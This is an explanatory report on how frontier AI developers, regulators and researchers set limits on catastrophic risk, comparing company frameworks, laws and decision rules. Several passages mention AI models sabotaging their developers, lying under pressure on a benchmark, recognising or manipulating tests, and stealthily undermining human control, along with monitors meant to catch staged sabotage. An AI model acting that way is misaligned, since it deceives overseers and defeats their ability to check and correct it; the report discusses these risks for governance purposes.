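In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it would do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says the rewrite is already under way. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the existing document, much of it from 2023, no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

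Two weeks later, Astra received its Critical rating under the old framework. No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by the end of November. In the meantime, OpenAI has begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

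It's debatable whether OpenAI followed the old instruction to halt. The 2025 framework allowed development to continue once OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work and described new safeguards in its August posts, but continued smaller-scale development under stricter controls. If the measures in those posts satisfy the framework's condition, OpenAI probably complied. But the framework may have required a general standard that outsiders could compare with those measures, which the posts don't provide.

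### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic's first policy set a precise limit that nobody could confidently check. It called for testing models with enough of a safety margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026).

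Anthropic completely rewrote its scaling policy in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and has revised it several times since. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
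| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current classifiers, vetted access, security and testing | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, with much stronger security for model weights |
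| Has enough access and ability that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible | Publish the model's capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automates or greatly speeds up the work of large research teams | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess alignment and get an outside review | Make strong arguments about misuse by states, misuse by employees and harm from the AI itself |

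Anthropic's threshold for sabotage, an important route to loss of control, applies once sabotage is plausible, even if nobody has measured how likely it is or shown that a model has tried it. This makes the threshold more inclusive than OpenAI's tracked categories but also more subjective, since two experts could look at the same model and disagree about what is plausible.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact and, for now, applies only to AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one. If a normal year of progress were equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a year at the doubled pace would be equivalent to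 using 81 times as much, because the gains multiply.

Anthropic in effect recommends a safety case at these thresholds. It chose arguments over fixed tests because it can't yet specify which evaluations or safeguards future models will need. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and would prefer an independent body to judge the arguments.

Anthropic's own commitments are looser. Its roadmap contains public goals that are "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews of these reports and approves the choice of reviewers.

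Anthropic has handled doubt about a threshold differently from OpenAI. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its earlier thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling out the threshold confidently was becoming difficult and depended on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every significantly more capable model, so it took a precaution similar to the one the threshold would have required, without treating the model as having reached it.

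### Limits that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both worry that a careful developer could fall behind a careless one, and their policies deal with this in opposite ways.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them, and remain more protective than the rival. This last condition limits how far OpenAI can go, but it would leave a lot of room if the rival were very careless.

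Anthropic follows its own, looser plan and aims to meet the stricter industry recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Before version 3 of its policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

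This is partly true, but if every developer waited until it was confident about the others before adopting stricter measures, perhaps none would adopt them. OpenAI's approach avoids that problem because its safeguards apply until a rival gives it a reason to weaken them. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but it is not required to.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

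Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further mitigation. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google DeepMind added manipulation a few months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its policy. When a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model.

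Google DeepMind's framework also has an exploratory approach to misalignment. A model reaches the threshold if it understands its own situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that nobody can rule out its seriously undermining human control. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind also noted that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

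xAI has the most precise limit for loss of control. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it made deployment conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise appear to believe. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that lied 499 times would pass and one that lied 500 times would fail.

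Anyone who can run the benchmark can check xAI's limit, unlike a limit such as "sufficiently minimize". But it is hard to see why a model that lies 49% of the time would be safe enough, or how much a lower rate would reduce the chance of losing control. A model might also recognise the benchmark as a test. The limit is easy to measure mainly because it covers only a small part of the risk.

### How outsiders judge the frameworks

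*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The assessment gave each company percentage scores on these criteria and combined them into an overall score.

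Overall scores were low, from 8% to 35%. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and measures against loss of control were also weak. A company could have scored about 52% by adopting the best existing practices from across the group, so unsolved scientific problems don't fully explain the low scores.

The percentages measure how well companies' written frameworks meet the assessment's criteria, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that a company has removed 30% of the risk. Different criteria could change the ranking. A company's score would be too low if it did more than its framework promised, and could be too high if it broke those promises. The assessment came out before Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but its finding on risk tolerance still seems relevant because neither document gives a maximum probability of catastrophe.

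The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has the more basic objection that the frameworks imply a confidence nobody can justify. Pairing thresholds with safeguards suggests that developers will notice a dangerous capability in time and that the safeguards will be good enough. There is little evidence for either assumption, especially for loss of control.

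Developers reply that the science of measuring these risks is immature and that their policies will improve with it. Anthropic says it can't give highly specific details of future evaluations and can't guarantee that its measures will keep working as models learn to detect and manipulate tests.

The immaturity of the science explains the lack of precise probabilities, but it is a much weaker defence of going ahead, because science that can't show a model is dangerous may also be unable to show that it is safe. OpenAI accepted this reasoning for Astra's cyber capabilities and restricted the model before it had proof that it was dangerous. Its tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, and outsiders can't tell from them how much doubt would make the company stop.

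## Who may accept a catastrophic risk on behalf of others?

A risk appetite rests on the assumption that whoever sets the limit also bears the loss, which is mostly false for a catastrophe. When the haulage directors put £2 million at stake, they risk their shareholders' money. But if a solvent tanker overturns beside the reservoir, most of the loss falls on people who drink the water, who didn't choose the road and don't benefit from the fuel it saves. Better measurements or safeguards wouldn't make the assumption true.

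### A loss larger than the firm

Suppose a spill would do £2 billion of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The reservoir road saves £50,000 a year in fuel. The firm can lose at most the £10 million it has.

| Per year | The firm | Everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel saved | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Expected loss from a spill | £10,000 | £2 million |
| Result | Gains £40,000 | Lose £1.95 million |

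Directors who looked only at the firm's accounts would use the road. A poorer firm with £1 million to lose would have even more reason to, because its expected loss would be only £1,000. Risk capacity normally limits risk appetite, but it measures how much loss the firm can survive and leaves out the harm to its neighbours.

Victims can sue afterwards, but they can recover only what the firm has. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. No AI developer could pay for a pandemic of that size, and no payment would help the people it killed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability alone would ensure safety. The blogger Zvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

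The people who benefit from AI and the people it puts at risk partly overlap. Outsiders gain too if AI leads to new medicines, and a developer's staff could die in a pandemic like anybody else. Still, people who expect to become rich from a technology may reasonably accept a risk that their neighbours would refuse. British nuclear regulation makes some allowance for this by setting the upper boundary for a worker's risk of death at ten times that for a member of the public.

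### Can a company's board decide?

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, thinks the decision to accept a catastrophic risk on behalf of others is beyond any board. Board Agenda summarises his argument in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (2023). He was writing soon after OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned a week later, after investors, including Microsoft, put pressure on the board.

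Tallarita argues that a company with a serious social purpose has to restrain both its investors and its executives, and that nobody has yet designed a structure that reliably does so. Profit gradually weakens the purpose, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Independent directors don't solve the problem unless something encourages them to pursue the social goal. They also need cognitive distance, his term for a view of the risks that differs from the developers' own. He suspects that the old board had too little because it contained many AI experts, and that the new one may have too little because it contains more conventional business people. He thinks that if AI became uncontrollable, even a board that cared about safety would be too late to shut it down.

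A single boardroom dispute is weak evidence for these claims. OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid", so the episode is better evidence that investors can defeat a board than that a board misjudged a risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training to work on safety, so companies do sometimes give up a commercial advantage. But even if Tallarita's problem were solved and a board had complete control over its company, the directors would still be choosing a risk for people who never appointed them.

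### What developers know and what they may decide

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know the most about their models. They can test a model months before anyone outside sees it. They can also change a limit in a week, whereas a regulator that took a year might set a limit for models that were already obsolete. Regulators also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to derive a limit, whereas the FAA could use an accident record to set its limit for airliners. A limit based on a guess could block useful models or give dangerous ones official approval.

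*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It accepts that developers have the technical expertise but argues that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. It also points out that developers lack some of the necessary data. A government is better placed than an AI company to find out which groups want to make a weapon and how skilled they are. And a developer sees mainly the risk it creates itself, while the public bears the risk from all developers.

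Aviation separates estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. The manufacturer calculates how often its airliner's systems will fail, because it knows them best, and the FAA sets the frequency it will accept. Engineers' technical knowledge doesn't give them special authority to decide how many passenger deaths are acceptable. A regulator can set the acceptable level of risk without choosing every precaution. Caputo and colleagues describe one scheme in which developers choose their own safeguards, provided the safeguards reduce the risk to a socially acceptable level, and another in which the regulator mandates particular safeguards. They think the second may suit a period when the science of safeguards is immature.

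### What the law requires

None of the three main sets of rules for frontier AI follows the aviation model.

| | Who chooses the acceptable level of risk | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | The FAA | No certificate unless the manufacturer shows that its design complies |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Criteria set in advance, a safety margin, and no release if the developer's own criteria rule it out |
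| California's SB 53 | The developer | A duty to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers that follow it must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable, but only for risks outside a fixed list that includes loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that signs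 the Code therefore can't leave out loss of control on the grounds that it is hard to measure, and has to find something relevant about the model that it can measure.

The Code has looser requirements for the estimate of the risk itself. A developer may express it as a word such as "moderate", a position on a matrix of likelihood and severity, or a numerical range for the probability and the damage. The developer then has to leave a safety margin, which, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, must allow for gaps in its tests and the chance that somebody gets round the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

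CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but considers it critical that they decide in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. This constrains a company under commercial pressure to release a finished model, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a high tolerance in the first place.

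SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. The law defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but it sets no maximum probability for one. A large developer must publish a framework that states its thresholds and explains how it applies safeguards, and then follow it. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore comply with these rules while accepting a high risk of catastrophe, as long as its own framework allowed it.

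This arrangement can also discourage precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found that companies' risk tolerances were hard for outsiders to verify. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps its own scaling policy alongside it, so the document that legally binds the company may not be the one it follows.

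New York came closer to setting a limit. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer's own policy allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act drops the ban and follows California's approach, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

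### More dangerous than what?

Even a firm with a strict limit has to decide what to compare its model with. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, is easier to measure than total risk, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider it a sensible approach in general. But if a new model would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack to 33 in a million a year (an invented figure), its marginal risk would depend heavily on the baseline.

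| Baseline | Risk at the baseline, in a million | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 23 |
| The models of 2023 | 12 | 21 |
| The company's previous model | 30 | 3 |
| A rival's current model | 35 | Nothing |

The same model can appear to more than triple the risk or not increase it at all, depending on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Koessler and colleagues add that increases in risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

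A baseline that moves with each release also allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned of. For example, if a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk of the model it replaces, risk can increase with every release.

| Release | Risk, in a million | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
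| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

All five releases pass, and the risk rises by 61%. If the regulator had instead capped the risk at 25% above the starting level, the third release would have failed. In practice, nobody would notice the individual increases. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to rule out even a doubling of their success, so a test of that kind could not detect a 10% change.

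The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and says companies or regulators should set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring anything against it. It also says the added risk could stay low as models improve if society strengthens its defences. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues especially against comparing one open model with the previous one, since developers can't recall either.

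European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. Applied to the five releases, this rule would have kept the risk at 100 in a million. It works well for railways because existing trains are already acceptably safe. It would be less reassuring for AI if existing models were already too dangerous.

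### "Somebody else will release it anyway"

The most serious defence of using rivals as the baseline is that a firm which refuses alone may change very little. The hauliers had the same defence for the reservoir road. Williams and colleagues report that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

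They doubt that a developer could establish the facts this defence needs. The developer would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Judging a competitor's model from outside is presumably harder than judging one's own, which can itself be difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection in 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

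The defence is also stronger for some risks than for others. An attacker needs only one model, so a second unprotected model may add little to the risk of misuse, although Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths could be more useful to an attacker together. The defence is weaker for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system is a separate source of danger, even if a rival's AI has already escaped.

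*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one developer's share of the total risk can't be negligible, because there are only three to ten frontier developers and each should account for between a third and a tenth of it. A commenter disagrees and gives the example of three developers that are each independently 80% likely to cause the catastrophe. The total risk would then be 99.2%, and if one developer stopped, it would fall only to 96%.

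The arithmetic is right, but it depends on each developer having an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each had a 1% chance, the total risk would be about 3%, and one developer's withdrawal would cut it by a third, to about 2%. So in this calculation, a firm's restraint makes little difference only if its rivals are extremely dangerous. A developer that uses the argument is in effect claiming that the total risk is very high, which is a better reason to ask a government to stop every developer than to call its own contribution acceptable.

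A firm's choice can also influence its rivals. Williams and colleagues worry that a single company with weak safeguards could lead many others to drop theirs at the same time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the opposite effect. He writes that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but restraint does sometimes spread. OpenAI, for example, matched Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

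### What would the public accept?

Nobody seems to have good evidence on what probability of an AI catastrophe the public would accept. Caputo and colleagues suggest starting with surveys, or with revealed preferences, which means inferring what level of risk people would accept from the risks they already take.

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr used people's behavior to estimate how much risk they accept. He concluded that they accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from ones that others impose on them. If that held for AI, the public's limit would be far stricter than the one a developer would infer from how people drive. But people can live with a risk without accepting it. When Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed people in 1978, respondents thought that many of the risks around them were too high.

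Polls about AI measure attitudes, not what probability of disaster people would accept. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The majority view is far from what developers are doing, but it doesn't give a regulator a maximum acceptable probability, because "proven safe" could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster to one person and 1 in a billion to another. Asking people for that probability directly may not work either, because even AI researchers gave inconsistent answers about extinction depending on the wording, and most people have had less practice with small probabilities.

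Ziosi and colleagues mention panels drawn from several groups as another way to involve the public. Britain's nuclear limits grew out of a public inquiry, and anybody could dispute the regulator's figures once they were published. People outside an AI company can't dispute a risk tolerance that the company hasn't stated.

### Limits shared between laboratories

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt common limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first limit, this would include showing that people can monitor the model. OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at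 a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let careful companies avoid that disadvantage.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and nobody has to list dangerous skills in advance to use it.

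But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the improvement that comes from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its score. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. A developer could at most use perplexity to decide when to check its monitoring. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first cut-off or the evidence a developer would need to pass the check.

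A shared limit would address the complaint that restraint is pointless while rivals carry on. It wouldn't settle who may accept the risk, because if the laboratories negotiated the limit among themselves, the people who stand to gain would still be setting it. OpenAI agrees that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but its post leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

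Amodei's own proposals, published the same day, give the state a larger role. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that under these proposals the government could block models it judged unsafe, and developers would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before going further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This arrangement is much closer to aviation's. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to ban superintelligent AI permanently, which would amount to Congress declaring that it has no appetite for the risk.

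An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to accept a risk on behalf of its voters. But a pandemic or an AI system beyond human control wouldn't stop at the American border, and most of the people it could kill can't vote in American elections.

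## How can a limit be set when neither the risk nor the safeguards can be measured well?

Anyone setting a limit on a catastrophic risk has to word it so that it works even when the estimates are poor. Suppose an AI developer promises to keep the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at or below 1 in 10,000 a year. It asks a panel of experts about its next model, and their estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. These figures are invented, but real forecasters can disagree badly. When Parry and colleagues asked about a major human-caused outbreak, even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

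### One panel, three verdicts

The developer could turn the lowest and highest estimates into a single figure in several ways.

| How it combines them | Result | Compared with the limit | Share of the risk that extra safeguards would have to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean: multiply the two and take the square root | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly at the limit | None |
| Arithmetic mean: add the two and halve the total | About 1 in 200 | About 50 times the limit | 98% |
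| Upper end of the range | 1 in 100 | 100 times the limit | 99% |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, so the pooling rule alone decides whether the developer may go ahead.

Which mean is better depends on why the experts disagree. If one expert understands the danger and the other doesn't, and nobody can tell which one does, there is an even chance that the risk is 1 in 100, and the arithmetic mean is correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are guessing at the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Experts who disagree about loss of control often disagree about theory, such as whether training gives models aims of their own, and this is a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean. The formula for flawed arguments is also a reason to distrust the lowest estimates.

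The choice of experts also matters. If the developer replaced its most optimistic expert with one who said 1 in 100 million, the geometric mean would fall to a tenth of the limit, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. An expert who said zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said. The arithmetic mean is vulnerable to high estimates, and would rise to 500 times the limit if the most pessimistic expert said 1 in 10.

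A developer that chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can therefore choose the verdict. It needs to fix the rule beforehand, along with the members of the panel and the exact question they will answer. It should also say whether a risk exactly at the limit is a breach, which would decide this case if the rule were the geometric mean.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The developer could also compare the expected harm with the expected benefit. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the model would bring society $20 billion of benefits in a year.

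| Chance of catastrophe in the year | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 million | Gain of about $20 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Gain of $19 billion |
| 1 in 200 | $50 billion | Loss of $30 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Loss of $80 billion |

With benefits of $20 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 500. People who accept these values don't have to agree on the exact probability, only on whether it is above or below that point. The panel's estimates fall on both sides of it, so the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each expert. If the benefits were $200 billion, the break-even probability would be 1 in 50, and the panel's disagreement wouldn't affect the decision because all its estimates are below that.

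The break-even point is also 20 times as high as the developer's limit. This doesn't make the limit a mistake, because expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A stricter limit protects people who would be harmed by a catastrophe but wouldn't receive most of the profits.

Under **maximin**, people ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of releasing the model is a $10 trillion catastrophe, while holding it back seems to lose at most $20 billion of benefits, so the developer holds it back. It would do the same even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a trillion.

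The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to work out when this much caution is reasonable, in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, published in 2006. He took three conditions from John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threats have to be realistic, so that nobody can veto a project by inventing a disaster. For loss of control, reliable probabilities are clearly missing and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The dispute is mostly about how much the gains matter. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure cancer may care a great deal about them, but less if they think the same cure would arrive a few years later without it. Deciding whether a threat is realistic also requires a rough judgement of its probability,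 so maximin doesn't entirely avoid the need to estimate probabilities.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he argues that it is generally a terrible rule for regulators because it can sacrifice large benefits to prevent a very unlikely harm. He allows that it may make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities at all. Even then, he worries about cases where removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up a chance of some extraordinary benefit. AI may well be such a case. Holding back a model could also end in catastrophe, such as a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop. If both options could end equally badly, maximin gives no basis for choosing between them.

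**Robust decision making**, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described at RAND in 2003, starts with the options rather than with estimates of probability. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it. They prefer an option that does acceptably well across those futures to one that does best in a single forecast.

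Suppose the developer could also release the model in stages to vetted users. This would bring $14 billion in benefits, and the safeguards would remove 90% of the risk. The table shows the benefit minus the expected loss, in billions of dollars.

| Option | If the risk is 1 in a million | If the risk is 1 in 100 | Most it could fall short of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −80 | 84 |
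| Release in stages | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Staged release is never far from the best choice. But that result assumes the safeguards remove 90% of the risk, so the analysts would then vary that figure. Staged release turns out to be better than holding the model back if the safeguards remove at least about two-thirds of the risk, and worse if they remove less. The developer can now ask whether its safeguards are that effective, which may be easier to answer than whether the risk is nearer to 1 in a million or 1 in 100. The method can still fail if the analysts leave out the future that actually happens.

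### Five ways to write the limit

These decision rules lead to different kinds of limit. The developer could write any of the following, or several together.

| Form | An example |
|---|---|
| Numerical threshold that informs capability thresholds | We choose our capability thresholds to keep the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at or below 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Paired indicators | If a model completes 20% of our sabotage tasks, our monitors must stop at least 90% of staged attempts |
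| Prohibition | No model may run AI experiments that a person hasn't approved |
| Safety case | No large training run starts until the reviewers accept a written argument that it is safe enough |
| Small steps | No run uses more than twice the computing power of the last, and training stops if a model reaches the internet |

### A number behind the capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues would have the developer start with the risk limit, here 1 in 10,000, and use it to set a capability threshold that the developer can test for. The developer would trace how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, then set the threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk passes the limit. It would also work out which safeguards would keep the risk under the limit once a model reaches that threshold.

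A numerical risk limit would be useful even though staff would mostly test a model's abilities. Without one, a developer can't tell whether its thresholds for hacking and for biology are equally strict, and it could spend most of its safety budget on the smaller danger. Setting the limit in advance also stops the developer from adjusting its tolerance to suit a finished model, and leaves it free to find better safeguards.

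Koessler and colleagues concede that, besides relying on unreliable estimates, a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. A developer that cannot move the limit can lower its estimate instead, and a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 leaves plenty of room to do so. They suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people about each stage of an attack. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to manipulate the overall estimate.

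Choosing the number is also difficult. Many regulators have copied limits from other industries, but those limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Dutch nuclear regulators accept a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so the acceptable probability falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold. A developer could use a similar scale to set a stricter limit for a pandemic than for a disaster that kills as many people as an airliner crash.

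The AI developer would also have to say what the limit covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million. If the AI developer applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 separately to each of ten routes to loss of control, it could accept a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

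Because the estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform decisions, not determine them. Exceeding it might require the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to pay for another round of outside tests. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. That is sensible advice for an honest company, but with estimates this poor, a company will nearly always have a reason to distrust them. In the invented case, using the arithmetic mean would send the matter to the board, which could still approve the model.

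### Pairing a danger sign with a required safeguard

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the developer less discretion. They turn the number into pairs of indicators, one for the risk and one for the safeguards:

1. The developer sets its risk tolerance, here 1 in 10,000 a year.
2. It models the steps that lead to the harm, and experts estimate how likely each step is.
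3. It chooses a risk indicator, such as a score on a set of tasks, and the score at which it must act.
4. It works out how well the safeguards must perform at that score, and chooses an indicator to test them.
5. If a model reaches the score and the safeguards fall short, development stops until they improve.

Experts would link the score to the risk. For example, Campos and colleagues suggest asking them which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. The experts answer separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. Scores on a benchmark built from such tasks would correspond to an estimate of real-world risk, which most benchmark scores do not.

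Once the developer has fixed the tolerance and the risk score, the required performance of the safeguards follows. With invented scores, the pairs might be:

| Share of sabotage tasks the model completes | Estimated yearly risk without safeguards | Share of the risk that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 40% | 1 in 100 | 99% |

If the best available safeguards remove 90% of the risk, the developer can't go beyond the second row. Campos and colleagues think this will be common, because few safeguards exist yet against the most serious dangers. Developers would then have to control the risk mainly by limiting what their models can do.

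An engineer can check both indicators without estimating the probability of catastrophe. The developer can also do most of the work, including risk modelling and choosing thresholds, before training ends. That leaves less to argue about when a model is ready and customers are waiting.

The middle column of the table is the weak point. If the experts underestimate the risk implied by a 20% score by a factor of ten, the safeguards have to remove 99% of the risk instead of 90%. Even if performance in tests matched the reduction in risk, testers would need about 300 trials without a failure to show this, instead of 30. In the invented case, the same model could need no extra safeguards or ones that remove 99% of the risk, depending on how the panel's estimates are pooled. Paired indicators therefore move the pooling problem to an earlier stage, where people can at least settle it before they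 know which answer would suit them.

The pairs also cover only the routes to harm that somebody has modelled. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A test of what such a model learned in training would miss dangerous information it reads in a user's files. Campos and colleagues want testers to search for new dangers without a fixed list, and developers to revise the risk model when testers find one.

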